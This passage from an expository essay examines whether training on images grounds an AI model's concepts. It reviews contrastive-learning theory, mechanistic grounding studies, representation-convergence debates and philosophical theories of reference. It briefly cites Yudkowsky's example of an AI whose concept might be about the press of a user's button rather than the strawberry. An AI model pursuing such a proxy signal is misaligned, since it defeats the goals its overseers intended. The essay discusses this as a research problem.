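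The proof requires f₁ and f₂ to be smooth and invertible, so a picture or a text fully determines the factors behind it. It also requires that every style factor have some chance of changing, that the factors vary continuously, and that each encoder output exactly as many numbers as there are content factors. Real captions don't meet these conditions, if only because words are discrete.

Daunhawer and colleagues therefore ran experiments. In simulations that met most of the conditions, they could predict the content from the encoders' output almost perfectly (R² of 0.95 or more) but could not predict the factors specific to one modality at all. They then rendered scenes of a coloured object, such as a cow or a teapot, under a spotlight and generated a sentence about each scene.

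| Factor | In the picture? | In the text? | Did the encoders keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and position of the object | Yes | Yes, always matching | Yes, unless the vectors had fewer than three or four dimensions |
| Colour of the object | Yes | Yes, but the same colour could get different names | Yes, if the vectors had room |
| Rotation of the object, position of the spotlight, colour of the background | Yes | No | Mostly not |
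| Phrasing of the sentence | No | Yes | Partly; it could be predicted with 48–80% accuracy |

Contrastive training tends to keep cues that images and captions share and drop the rest, so captions influence which visible differences the encoder keeps. If people caption real and plastic strawberries alike, the shine of the plastic appears only in the pictures, and keeping it doesn't help the encoder match pictures to captions. An encoder trained on pictures alone might have kept it.

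Training can also preserve the wrong cues. The theorem covers the content factors only as a block, so an encoder's output may be any invertible function of all of them together. If strawberries always appear with leaves, the vector may have no separate part for the fruit. The encoders in the experiment discarded the background colour, but the experimenters had chosen that colour independently of the text. In ordinary photographs, the background is often correlated with the caption, as leaves are with the word "strawberries". Daunhawer and colleagues conclude that, without a limit on the size of the vectors, contrastive training can keep any shared factor, even one that matches only loosely across the two modalities.

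Additional senses might help separate some of these factors. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) extends this kind of result to several modalities, where the factors shared by each subset of modalities can be recovered as a block. A robot that both photographed and squeezed the fruit could, in principle, learn a difference that no caption mentions.

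### Where the picture meets the word

These results concern what information an encoder keeps. A language model that takes in pictures must also use the information it receives when it produces a word. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens in small models they trained from scratch.

Most of their experiments use no pictures. They took transcripts of speech between adults and young children, which include notes about what is going on, and gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for the speech. The model therefore started with no link between "book" in a note and "book" in speech. After training, they gave the model a note that a child had asked for a new book, followed by the spoken words "I love this". They measured the surprisal of "book" as the next word (the negative logarithm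 of its probability) and compared it with the surprisal after a note about something else, such as a toy. They did this for 100 common nouns.

As training went on, the right note made the spoken word much easier to predict. This happened in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and in Mamba-2, a newer architecture. It didn't happen in LSTMs, an older design that compresses everything read so far into a fixed-size summary. Early in training, the effect was strongest for words whose two tokens often appeared near each other. That relationship later weakened while the effect kept growing, so co-occurrence doesn't fully explain the effect.

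In a transformer with 12 layers, the link formed mainly in layers 7 to 9. It depended on a few attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the input to another. These heads, which Wu and colleagues call aggregate heads, carry information from the word in the note to the position just before the spoken word, where the model predicts that word. Late in training there were about seven. Disabling them raised the average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, while disabling the same number of other randomly chosen heads left it at 4.76.

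Wu and colleagues repeated the test with photographs in place of notes, using conversations about the photographs and a vision model, DINOv2, that had trained without any text. For the mismatched cases, an image generator repainted the part of the photograph that contained the object. The effect was similar but smaller. Disabling the aggregate heads in the fully trained model raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, compared with 8.11 when randomly chosen heads were disabled. In the full-scale LLaVA model, they found many heads with the same pattern but didn't test the effect of disabling them.

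Repainting the object leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged, so the model must be using something in the part of the picture where the object is. But the heads pass on whatever the vision model recorded there, and the test didn't include convincing fakes, so a head that responded equally to strawberries and plastic copies could have passed.

### Ratings by people and by models

Comparing models' ratings of words with people's gives a broader but cruder view of what training on images changes. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares four models' ratings of about 4,442 words with two large surveys of English speakers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images. The ratings covered seven qualities not directly tied to the senses, such as pleasantness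 and size. They also covered six senses and five parts of the body, with questions such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it.

People disagree about such ratings too, so Xu and colleagues used the agreement between two people as a benchmark. The table gives the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

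| Domain | GPT-3.5 (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | PaLM (text) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tied to the senses | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Senses | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Movement | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

They also compared how each model and each person arranged the words relative to one another, for example whether "pasta" was closer to "noodles" than to "roses". For the two GPT models, the correlation with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for qualities not tied to the senses or movement, but about 0.21 lower for movement. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both.

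To look for an effect of images, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly people's ratings on each dimension correlate with their ratings for vision. The correlation was 0.69 for ease of imagining and 0.01 for taste. If training on images caused the improvement, GPT-4 should have gained most over GPT-3.5 on the dimensions most correlated with vision. It did. The correlation with vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

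The 70% is hard to interpret because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in much more than images, and OpenAI discloses little about how it trained either model, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Some of their results suggest that other differences matter. On taste, GPT-3.5's agreement with people fell 2.79 standard deviations short of the human benchmark and GPT-4's fell only 0.05 short, though photographs presumably teach little about taste. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on text without images, performs about as well as GPT-4. Their results fit the idea that images improve visual concepts, but can't show how much of GPT-4's gain came from images.

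Ratings may also overstate how closely models match people, because the question names the quality being rated. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) instead asked 21 models to list four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". They then sorted the answers into sensory and motor experience, feelings and inner states, social matters, and word association, and compared the proportions for each noun with those in people's answers.

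The best model's answers had an average correlation of 0.37 with people's, compared with an estimated correlation of about 0.97 between two groups of people. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and they resembled one another more than they resembled people. In a second experiment, with 236 abstract words and different categories, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91. But when Chlapanis and colleagues had the same models rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, the best reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89. The models could apparently judge how strongly a word relates to emotion or touch when asked, but they didn't draw on this as people do when they answered freely.

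Chlapanis and colleagues don't separate the effect of images from other differences between models. But the models they examine most closely include Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, all of which can process images, so adding images hasn't been enough to close the gap. They also cite a 2021 study in which training with pictures brought a model's representations closer to human judgments for pairs of concrete words but did little for abstract ones.

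### Whether text reaches the same structure

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that networks converge on a common representation of the world as they grow and train on more data, whatever kind of data they train on. If so, a large enough text-only model would eventually arrange concepts much as a vision model does, and training on images would at most speed this up.

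Huh and colleagues tested this with 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model placed nearest to it. They also found the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to the picture's caption, and counted how many of these belonged to the ten nearest pictures. An overlap of three gives a score of 0.3, and chance would give about 0.01. Stronger language models scored higher, which looked like convergence between language and vision models.

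In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that such a small collection can reveal only coarse agreement. With 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. With millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures, the overlap between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on large collections, so the fall isn't just a result of having more pictures to choose from. When they instead set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection's size, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable.

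Koepke and colleagues had a Gemini model write captions of up to 500 words for a standard set of photographs. Longer captions increased the agreement between vision and language models, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. Vision and language models agreed 83–92% as well as two vision models do on a measure that gives most weight to broad categories, but only 51–58% as well on one that ranks every pair of pictures by distance. Newer language models also did not follow the original trend. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than the newer models' average did.

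The Wikipedia captions may partly explain that last result. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 language models on three sets of captioned pictures. They measured the correlation between the models' scores on a general knowledge test and their overlap with a vision model. It was 0.66 on DOCCI, a set with careful captions written by people, 0.46 on the Wikipedia set, and 0.26 on another set with short captions. The DOCCI correlation was still 0.59 after they cut the captions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. With good captions, separately trained vision and language models reached an overlap above 0.3, which was higher than the overlap between CLIP's two encoders, even though CLIP had trained on matched pairs. Two models of the same kind reached about 0.5.

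Herbst and colleagues make a good case that the trend continues, but they measured it with ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures, the coarse scale that Koepke and colleagues had criticised. The same problem affects *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), which found that some similarity scores rise with network size even when there is no real similarity. Correcting for this removed most of the evidence for convergence in the overall arrangement of concepts, but the overlap between neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that with so few pictures, this "local" overlap is itself coarse agreement about categories. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains the disagreement by ranking the measures by strictness. The original hypothesis claims the strictest kind of agreement, but the evidence for it comes from neighbour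 overlap, which is close to the weakest.

Balestriero and LeCun (2026) argue in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* that convergence between models' representations depends more on the training method than on scale. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns to give similar vectors to two views of the same thing, while a second term in its loss stops it from giving everything the same vector. They prove that a vision model and a text model trained separately this way would learn the same arrangement of vectors, up to a rotation, if the pairs of views in both modalities connected the same states of the world. The proof also requires the best solution to be unique apart from rotation.

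For text, two people's captions of the same scene would be good views, because they share the scene but not the wording. Next-token prediction pairs the start of a document with its continuation, and these share an author and a style as well as a subject. Balestriero and LeCun argue that this is why language models align only partly with vision models and need so much data to do it. Their text encoder, with 109 million parameters, reached an overlap of 0.184 with DINOv2 on the Wikipedia set. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger, reached 0.154.

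The encoder never processes a picture, but its training still depends on pictures. They determine which texts count as descriptions of the same scene, and an image-captioning model wrote two of the three texts for each picture. The result is therefore better evidence about a good way to use information from pictures than about what a model could learn from ordinary text. The theorem also assumes that each observation fully determines the state of the world, which a caption never does.

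Gideoni and colleagues think that this gap between captions and pictures rules out full convergence at any scale. If a picture is a single shade of green and its caption is "green", a model can't learn the shade from the caption, however much it trains. In one of their examples, a vision model gave two photographs of city streets a similarity of 0.96, but their captions, one about red double-decker buses and the other about an old building with a spire, scored 0.44. In another, two captions about a small bird on a branch scored 0.97, while their photographs scored −0.06.

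Gideoni and colleagues also tested the models on 15,455 analogies, such as Paris is to France as London is to the UK. A model captures this analogy if subtracting "Paris" from "France" and adding "London" gives a result close to "UK". The right answer was among the ten nearest concepts more than 75% of the time for every text model, and less than 45% of the time for every vision model. Analogies about countries may be an unfair test for models trained on photographs, but the results show that text and vision models arrange some concepts differently. Gideoni and colleagues accept that partial convergence is likely.

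The test results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Separately trained vision and language models arrange broad categories in fairly similar ways, but their arrangements match much less closely within each category. It's still unclear how much of that gap better captions or training methods could close. A goal about strawberries depends on the finer differences, because a realistic plastic strawberry would sit close to a real one in any coarse arrangement. As with GPT-3's colour words, even a perfect match wouldn't establish what either arrangement is about, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out.

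## Whether images change what a concept picks out

Eichholtz (2023), in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, describes and disputes Søgaard's proposal to build a system that matches a language model's vectors for words to a vision model's vectors for objects. The word "strawberry" would then lead to the object whose vector has the corresponding position in the vision model. Søgaard thinks this would be progress on the grounding problem.

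Some evidence supports the proposal. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a study in which Søgaard and two colleagues compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 vision models trained only on images, and found linear maps between the two kinds of models' representation spaces. Coelho Mollo and Millière also cite a study in which a linear map from a vision model into a language model's input was often enough for the language model to caption pictures accurately.

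### Why a match isn't enough

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised an objection to Bertrand Russell that applies here. Russell held that science reveals only the structure of the physical world, the pattern of relations among its parts. Newman replied that structure alone tells us almost nothing about the world, because a relation can be any set of pairs, so any collection with enough things has whatever structure we like.

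Suppose a model has three word vectors, with "strawberry" close to "raspberry" and both far from "bus". We can pair "strawberry" with the Moon, "raspberry" with a particular bus, and "bus" with a piece of fruit, then define a relation that holds only between the Moon and that bus. The vectors and the things now match perfectly, but the match shows only that there are three things.

A defender of the proposal can count only relations that nobody invented for the purpose, such as looking alike. Nothing guarantees a match in such relations, so the matches found for language and vision models are real discoveries. But then something other than structure has to explain why the vectors stand for things that look alike and not for things related in some invented way. Even genuine relations can fail to settle what a word refers to. If the words "left" and "right" swapped referents, each would still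 be the opposite of the other. Only some further fact, such as that most people are right-handed, could show which is which.

The proposal also doesn't connect the word "strawberry" to the fruit itself, because a vision model's vectors are representations too. Training on images may only add pictures to Harnad's dictionary. A learner who looks up "strawberry" would find a picture beside the string of characters, but would still have to connect the picture to the fruit.

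Harnad's standard for grounding requires more than pictures. In *Vector Grounding?*, a reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière, Harnad (2023) writes that the word "apples" is directly grounded for someone who can recognise and manipulate apples in the world. He reports that about 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to define all the others in a dictionary. Sight isn't essential, since blind people can use their other experiences to make sense of what they are told about the visible world. A model trained on captioned photographs can recognise some objects, at least from pictures, but it can't manipulate them. Harnad thinks a language model that was also an autonomous robot would have a chance of meeting the standard if its abilities came close to a person's.

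### What a photograph is a sample of

One advantage of a photograph over a written description is that light from a particular strawberry reached the sensor without anyone having to put the fruit into words. That looks like the contact with samples that the causal-historical theory requires.

*Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms* (Reinikainen, 2024) describes an addition that the philosopher Michael Devitt made to Kripke's account. Later speakers who perceive a thing of the same kind can deliberately attach the word to it again, instead of only borrowing it from others. Text could at most let a model borrow the word "strawberry", while captioned photographs might attach the word to samples of the fruit again.

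However, the model's link to the fruit still depends on people, who chose the strawberry, framed the shot and captioned it with a word that already referred to strawberries. This is more like teaching a child an existing word than like naming something for the first time. As with borrowing, it is disputed whether a network perceives anything or applies a word deliberately. Some pictures captioned "strawberry" also come from image generators rather than from photographs of real strawberries. If, as Evans held, a name refers to the main source of the information associated with it, a small share of these pictures would not change what the model's concept refers to.

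Even a good photograph of a real strawberry doesn't settle which kind of thing the strawberry is a sample of. Devitt and Kim Sterelny gave the example of an echidna, a spiny Australian animal. Someone points at one and gives its kind a name. But the animal is also a monotreme (an egg-laying mammal), a mammal and a vertebrate, and pointing doesn't settle which of these kinds the name is for. This is called the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because something has to determine that the animal is being picked out as an echidna and not as a mammal.

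The problem extends to parts and properties. Reinikainen mentions that for a long time people could see only one side of the Moon, but the name they gave it applies to the whole Moon. Similarly, a photograph captioned "strawberry" shows one side of something that is also red, a fruit, and a member of a particular variety.

Devitt and Sterelny responded with a hybrid theory, on which the person doing the naming also has a description in mind, such as "this species of animal". The sample supplies the causal link, and the description rules out the other candidates. This seems to suit a model trained on both text and photographs, because its text contains many statements that strawberries are a kind of fruit. But the words in the description need referents too. If "species of animal" also got its referent with the help of a description, the words in that second description would need referents,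 and so on without end. Reinikainen points out that children learn "dog" before they learn "animal", which counts against a theory that seems to need the broader word first. The hybrid theory also loses part of the appeal of causal theories, because it requires the speaker to have a true description. Causal theories can explain how medieval scholars referred to magnets while being badly wrong about what magnets are.

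Max Deutsch denies that there is a problem. If someone pours hot acid into a glass beaker and the beaker breaks, the cause may have been the heat and not the acidity, and nobody finds that mysterious. Similarly, Deutsch thinks that when Adam meets a huge animal in a forest and names it "elephant", the cause of the naming is that the animal is an elephant, not that it is loud.

Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, replies that an effect nearly always depends on several properties at once. The beaker's shape and the thickness of its glass mattered as well as the heat. An explanation of why the beaker broke can include all of these, but a word needs one kind to refer to. Papic argues that which factor people single out as "the cause" depends on their interests, as when they blame a house fire on a candle and not on the oxygen in the room, so this choice can't provide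 an objective basis for reference.

A common way to test whether a property mattered is to ask what would have happened without it, as Papic does in arguing against Deutsch. For an image encoder given a picture of a strawberry, the answer depends on what replaces the strawberry. An empty plate would have produced a different vector, so it seems to matter that the object was a strawberry. But if a good plastic copy might have produced almost the same vector, only the appearance seems to matter.

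Reinikainen uses explanation to single out what a concept refers to. Being a cat, which he takes to be mostly a matter of genes and ancestry, explains most of what a person notices about a cat, such as its whiskers and the way it hunts. Being a mammal explains much less. He concludes that "cat" refers to cats even if the speaker has no description in mind. By the same reasoning, "strawberry" would refer to strawberries but not to plastic copies, because a factory mould explains why the copies look as they do.

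The argument seems to imply, wrongly, that someone who introduced the word "cat" after seeing a single Siamese named only the breed, because being a Siamese explains the cat's colouring as well as its whiskers. Reinikainen's account of broader words suggests a way to avoid this result. He thinks people can name animals in general by applying the word "animal" to several different species. A large collection of photographs has the same advantage over naming from a single example, because it is likely to include many varieties of strawberry.

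Reinikainen's view has an odd consequence when all the samples are fake. In a case invented by Amie Thomasson, ornithologists name a new bird the "Key sparrow", then discover that every one they observed was a robot planted by a birdwatcher who wanted to be famous. Thomasson thinks there are no Key sparrows, whereas Reinikainen thinks the ornithologists accidentally named the robots. If every training photograph captioned "strawberry" came from a catalogue of plastic display fruit, then on Reinikainen's view the photographs would attach the word to the plastic fruit, while the training text would pass on a word for the real fruit.

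Photographs of other objects also help rule out meanings that are too broad. If photographs of raspberries are captioned "raspberries", then "strawberry" isn't a word for fruit in general. But no number of photographs can narrow the possible meanings to one. The captions fit any set that includes every object captioned "strawberry" and no object captioned as something else. If m other objects have never been photographed, each can be in or out of the set, so 2^m sets still fit. Ten such objects leave 1,024 possible sets, and a new plastic strawberry on the pedestal could be one of the ten.

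In the 1980s, David Lewis proposed that some of these candidate sets follow real divisions in nature, and that a word refers to the most natural candidate that fits its use well enough. Philosophers call this view reference magnetism. The word "strawberry" would then refer to the set of strawberries rather than to the set of strawberries plus some plastic copies, which looks like an arbitrary mixture.

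It is less clear that magnetism would make the concept refer to strawberries rather than to everything that looks like a strawberry. Lewis ranked properties by how directly they can be defined in terms of fundamental physics, and a pattern of reflected light may be easier to define that way than a group of plants with a shared evolutionary history. Even if magnetism does make the concept refer to strawberries, it doesn't change what the network does. Lewis's view allows us to call the network's response to a plastic copy a mistake about strawberries, but the copy could still end up on the pedestal.

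### Adding "looks like this"

On the description theory, a photograph adds to the properties associated with a word by showing how the thing it names looks. The word could then be tied to something other than more words, as long as the vectors for pictures are themselves about how things look.

Whether adding a visual property makes the concept more accurate depends on how much weight that property gets. Suppose a text-only model associates "strawberry" with four equally weighted properties: being red, being edible, being sweet, and having grown on a plant of the genus *Fragaria*. Suppose also that the word refers to anything with more than half of the total weight. A raspberry has three of the four properties, so it wrongly qualifies. A plastic strawberry has only one, so it doesn't qualify. A bland fruit from some other plant that looked exactly like a strawberry would be red and edible,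 which gives it exactly half of the weight, so it would narrowly fail. The mock strawberry, a common garden weed, is fairly close to such a fruit.

Training on photographs adds "looks like this" with a weight of w, which raises the total to 4 + w. The objects now score as follows:

- The raspberry still scores 3, so it fails once w reaches 2.
- The plastic strawberry scores 1 + w, so it qualifies once w is more than 2.
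- The bland fruit scores 2 + w, so it qualifies as soon as w is more than 0.

Any weight large enough to keep out raspberries therefore lets in the bland fruit, and a slightly larger one also lets in the plastic strawberry. The numbers are illustrative, but the conflict doesn't depend on them.

 

Taking appearance into account helps a model rule out things that fit the written description but look wrong. It can also make the model accept things that look right but don't fit the description. Strictly requiring the right appearance as well as a fit with the description would avoid this second effect, since an added requirement can only narrow what a word covers. However, it would also exclude real strawberries that look unusual, such as white varieties, unless the training photographs included them.

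What a concept based on appearance picks out also depends on how the encoder represents appearance. If contrastive training has removed information about the shine of plastic, the encoder might represent two objects in nearly the same way even though a person could easily tell them apart.

### What training selects for

Under the selection theory, what a concept picks out depends less on the pictures than on what the training rewards. Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrated this in the 2023 version of their paper with an imaginary brain implant called a sensorigraph, which perfectly records everything a person senses and every movement they make, including speech. Millions of people receive one at birth. Engineers cut the recordings into clips, perhaps five seconds long, and train a network called the S-model to predict each clip from the ones before it. Given a few moments of someone's life,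 the S-model could continue them with sights, sounds and movements indistinguishable from a real recording.

The S-model would connect "strawberry" with the fruit's look, smell and taste, and with the movements of picking and eating it. It would have as much sensorimotor grounding as any system could. But its training would have the same form as a text-only model's. It would learn to predict the next item in a recording, and only the people who wore the implants would have had contact with strawberries. Coelho Mollo and Millière concluded that rich links among the senses are not enough for reference. They accepted that the recordings contain far more information about the world than text, but considered this a difference of degree.

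The thought experiment separates the two kinds of grounding well, but it doesn't prove that the S-model's concepts fail to refer. A state that carries information about strawberries would help the S-model predict what happens when someone bites into one, and training could preserve the state for that reason. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively accept similar reasoning for some text models. A model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that track the positions of the pieces, because those positions help predict the next move. Researchers have found such states and shown that they affect the model's output. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the argument is most plausible in formally constrained domains such as games, but it isn't obviously weaker for a network that predicts a stream of sights and movements.

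Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, which follows from their two conditions. Images aren't necessary if text-only models can meet both conditions, as they still maintain in the version of their paper published in February 2026. Images aren't sufficient because a model that takes in pixels may have learned to represent only patterns of pixels.

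Coelho Mollo and Millière use CLIP as an example of a model that has images but probably lacks reference. Its training rewards it for matching pictures with their captions, whether or not the captions are true. If a shop captions its plastic fruit "fresh strawberries", CLIP lowers its loss by matching the two, much as a text-only model can succeed by predicting a false sentence. They think that a language model adapted to take in images, such as LLaVA, can keep whatever reference it already had, but that the images don't supply any.

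Giving a model a robot body doesn't automatically help either. In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, a language model broke down spoken instructions into simple actions, and separate software carried them out. The developers didn't train the language model on whether the actions succeeded, so on the selection theory, the model's concept of a strawberry would be the same whether the robot delivered the fruit or dropped it.

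Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training vision-language-action models, by contrast, preserves at least some internal states because they help the system choose actions that bring about a certain result in the world. For example, training could preserve a state that carries information about where a strawberry is and how firmly to grip it, because that state helps the robot pick up strawberries. The images matter here because the system uses them to choose its actions.

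How far this goes depends on how the model was trained and on what objects. Many of these models learn by copying recorded movements, so the loss measures how closely they match the recording. Success in the world affects training only because people chose to record and keep movements that worked. If the robot practised with plastic strawberries, which don't bruise or rot, then putting a plastic one on the pedestal counted as success. Training would then have selected a state for carrying information about both real and plastic strawberries.

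Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's concepts don't correspond to human ones at all. A network might track a feature that is useful for prediction or control but that people have no word for. If so, its concept may refer neither to strawberries nor to things that look like them.

Cojocariu rejects the selection argument at an earlier step. He argues that selection theories are convincing for animals because the world does the selecting. A frog whose visual system responds to shadows instead of flies goes hungry. Training a language model, in his view, selects for acceptable language, and any connection with the world belongs to the people who judge that language. He imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their use of words like "outside" and "heavy" soon changes with their surroundings, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for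 fresh air until someone trains it on text from Mars.

Cojocariu doesn't think images solve the problem of grounding. A photograph of a cat preserves the layout and colours of the scene, and the cat helped to cause it, but he calls the photograph a trace that doesn't refer to the cat. He also thinks that adding a camera to a model trained on large batches of data wouldn't be enough. In his view, grounding develops through a series of encounters that matter to the organism having them.

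The photograph is a weak objection to Coelho Mollo and Millière, who already hold that an accurate causal record isn't enough. Cojocariu's point about who does the selecting is stronger, and it also applies to captions, since people decide what to write in them. It is weaker against a robot that learns from its own successes and failures, because whether the gripper lifts the strawberry doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Cojocariu could reply that nothing is at stake for the robot, but he would then need to explain why reference requires something to be at stake, and not just errors that change how the system behaves later.

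### Three objects on the pedestal

The table applies each theory to a real strawberry, a plastic one, and the bland fruit that looks identical. "Yes" means the object is among the things the concept refers to. The answers for the description theory use the invented weights from the example above.

| Theory | Training | Real strawberry | Plastic strawberry | Bland fruit that looks identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
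| Structure | Text only | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Structure | Words matched to pictures | Yes, if a match is enough | Probably, if it looks close enough | Yes, if a match is enough |
| Causal-historical | Text only | Yes, if the model can borrow the word | No | No |
| Causal-historical | Captioned photographs added | Yes, on the same condition or if photographs count as samples | No, unless most of the samples were plastic | No, unless most of the samples were this fruit |
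| Description | Text only | Yes, if the words in the description refer | No | No, but only narrowly |
| Description | Captioned photographs added | Yes | Only if appearance counts for a lot | Yes |
| Selection | Next-token prediction on text | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Selection | Captioned photographs added | Still doubtful | Still doubtful | Still doubtful |
| Selection | Robot training on success at tasks | Yes | Only if it counted as success in training | Unsettled, unless training treated it as a failure |

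The causal-historical verdicts on the bland fruit follow Reinikainen, who counts ancestry as part of what makes something a member of a biological kind. Putnam was more flexible. He imagined animals on Mars that look just like tigers but have silicon-based chemistry, and thought that whether they are tigers depends on the context. He even allowed that someone could say "lemon" and mean a plastic one. An edible fruit from the wrong plant may be close enough for someone who wants something to eat, but it wouldn't be for a botanist.

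Photographs don't change the verdict on the bland fruit from "yes" to "no" under any of the theories. This is expected because an encoder that receives only images must give two objects the same vector if their images are identical, however many photographs it has trained on. A concept may still refer to only one of them. Reinikainen notes that a hairless cat is a cat even if a speaker who has seen only very hairy ones wouldn't call it that. But to tell the objects apart, an AI choosing what to put on the pedestal would need other information, such as the taste of the fruit or a written record of which plant it came from.

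## Object, image or label: how far back a concept reaches

In Yudkowsky's example, the AI's concept could be about any link in the causal chain from the strawberry to the press of User2's button. Philosophers had the same difficulty explaining how a thought can be about a dog. The dog affects the brain only through light and nerves, and other things sometimes cause the same thought.

### Dogs, foxes and retinas

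Causal theories of mental content hold that a mental state gets its meaning from what causes it. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, imagine a state that occurs when a dog is in front of someone, and sometimes when a fox is some way off. We want to say that the state means "dog" and is mistaken when a fox causes it. But distant foxes also cause it, so it might mean "dog or distant fox", in which case there is no mistake. A theory that can't rule out the longer meaning can't explain how anyone is ever wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the logical term for "or".

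When someone sees a dog, the dog causes a pattern on the retina, and the pattern causes a mental state. The distality problem is to explain why that state is about the dog rather than the pattern, which is the nearer cause. For an AI with a webcam, the pixels correspond to the retinal pattern.

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a label with the word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the photograph as an iPod. This illustrates the disjunction problem. The answer was wrong if the state behind it was about iPods, but right if the state was about "iPods or things with 'iPod' written on them". CLIP is now five years old, so its error isn't evidence about how well current models cope with written labels. But the philosophical question doesn't depend on the error rate, because a model that made the same mistake once in a million pictures would still have a state with two kinds of cause.

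### What probabilities can't settle

Roche and Sober asked whether probabilities alone could solve both problems. The theories they examined determine what a state is about from only its possible causes and the probabilities that connect each cause to the state. These probabilities are among the easiest things to measure in a neural network. Researchers can count how often a unit is active when a strawberry is in view, and how often a strawberry is in view when the unit is active.

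They began with eight rules, two of which turned out to be equivalent.

| A state is about the cause that ... | Can it handle disjunction? | Can it handle distality? |
|---|---|---|
| is certain to be present when the state occurs | No | No |
| is certain to produce the state | Yes | No |
| makes the state more probable | Yes | No |
| is the most probable cause when the state occurs | No | Yes |
| makes the state most probable | Yes | No |
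| gains the most probability when the state occurs | Yes | No |
| adds the most to the state's probability | Yes | No |

An invented example shows why the rules favour different meanings. Suppose that when a state in the AI is active, the object is a real strawberry 90% of the time, a plastic one 8% and something else 2%. If the state is about its most probable cause, "real or plastic strawberry" is a better answer than "real strawberry", because its probability is 98% rather than 90%. Adding an alternative never lowers a probability, so this rule can't favour the shorter meaning.

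Now suppose instead that the state is about whatever makes it most probable. If real strawberries activate it 86% of the time and plastic ones 60% of the time, the figure for "real or plastic" is a weighted average of the two. It must be below 86%, so "strawberry" wins. But the image then causes trouble. Say that a strawberry produces a typical strawberry image 95% of the time, and that the state follows with a probability of 0.9 if that image occurs and 0.01 if it doesn't. The strawberry's own figure is

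Pr(state | strawberry) = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.86

This is lower than the image's 0.9, so the state would be about the image. The same is true whenever an object affects a state only through an image that the object doesn't always produce.

The rule that favours the most probable cause can avoid this result. One strawberry can produce many different images, so when the state occurs, a strawberry may be more probable than any particular image. However, this is also the rule that fails on plastic strawberries.

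Roche and Sober also combined the rules with "and" and "or" into 240 hybrids and proved that none can handle both problems. Replacing the rules with ordinary statistical correlation didn't help either, though they see some promise in a further repair. Their test was deliberately easy, since a rule only had to give the right answer for one possible set of probabilities, realistic or not. So on any of these rules, a close match between a unit's activity and the presence of strawberries isn't enough to make the unit about strawberries. A theory needs some further fact, and philosophers have proposed several.

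### Getting back to the object

Jerry Fodor proposed that a mental state is about the cause on which its other causes depend. *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that he thought foxes cause the "dog" state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but dogs could go on causing it if foxes stopped. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence.

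The proposal handles foxes better than it handles retinal patterns. Suppose that dogs cause the state through a single pattern on the retina. If that pattern stopped causing the state, dogs would stop causing it too, but if dogs came to look different, the pattern would still cause it. The link from dogs to the state therefore depends on the link from the pattern, and not the other way round, so the proposal makes the state about the pattern. In reality many patterns cause the state, so there may be no single link on which all the others depend, in which case the proposal assigns the state no meaning. It has a similar difficulty with things that nobody can tell apart, such as jadeite and nephrite before chemists could distinguish them. Neither mineral could stop causing the state unless the other did too. The same would be true of a real strawberry and a perfect plastic one.

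The labelled apple is also awkward for Fodor's theory, which requires CLIP's response to the written word to depend on its response to iPods now, not just in the past. CLIP may have learned to respond to the word because iPods and the word appeared with the same captions. But in the finished model, an engineer could presumably remove the response to an iPod's appearance and leave the response to the word.

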